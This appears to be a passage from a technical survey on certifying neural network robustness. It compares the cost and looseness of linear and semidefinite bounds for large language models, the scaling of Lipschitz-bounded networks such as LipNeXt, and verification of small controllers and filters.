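Measurements support linear bounds on networks with millions of neurons, but applying them to language models is still extrapolation. Running time alone might not rule this out. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons per token, or about 230 million neurons for a 100-token prompt. One backward pass per neuron would take on the order of 10²¹ operations, about three weeks at the peak speed of one H100. A single dense semidefinite matrix with a row for each of these neurons would fill about 420 petabytes. These estimates ignore the work for attention and for tuning the bounds. Looseness is the more serious problem for linear bounds, since even the 16-token digit classifier can almost never be certified at a perturbation of 0.03.

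Quadratic constraints might help with that looseness. Chiu and colleagues expect robustness questions to move from pixels to the internal representations of networks, where Euclidean balls are the natural perturbation sets. Llama-3.3-70B represents each token by 8,192 numbers, so the corners of a box around a ball in that space are about 90 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. That gap would favour their semidefinite constants over linear ones. But their experiments perturb only pixels, and their formulas apply to ReLU networks, not to the products and softmax functions in attention.

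Lipschitz-bounded networks have been measured at up to two billion parameters. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 features, which increased its parameters about 16-fold, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On the full dataset at radius 36/255, doubling the parameters from one to two billion added 0.9 points of certified accuracy and 1.1 points of clean accuracy. At that rate, matching ResNet-50's clean accuracy would take about 17 more doublings, or some 300 trillion parameters. Two measurements are too few to make this projection reliable, and more training data might change it, but they do not support the hope that scale alone will remove the accuracy loss.

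Small controllers and filters need the least extrapolation, because the measured networks are already that size. Both linear and semidefinite methods can handle a filter with a few hundred neurons and a few inputs. The controller comparisons did not establish at how many states a quadratic certificate overtakes input splitting, and this question is open for filters too.
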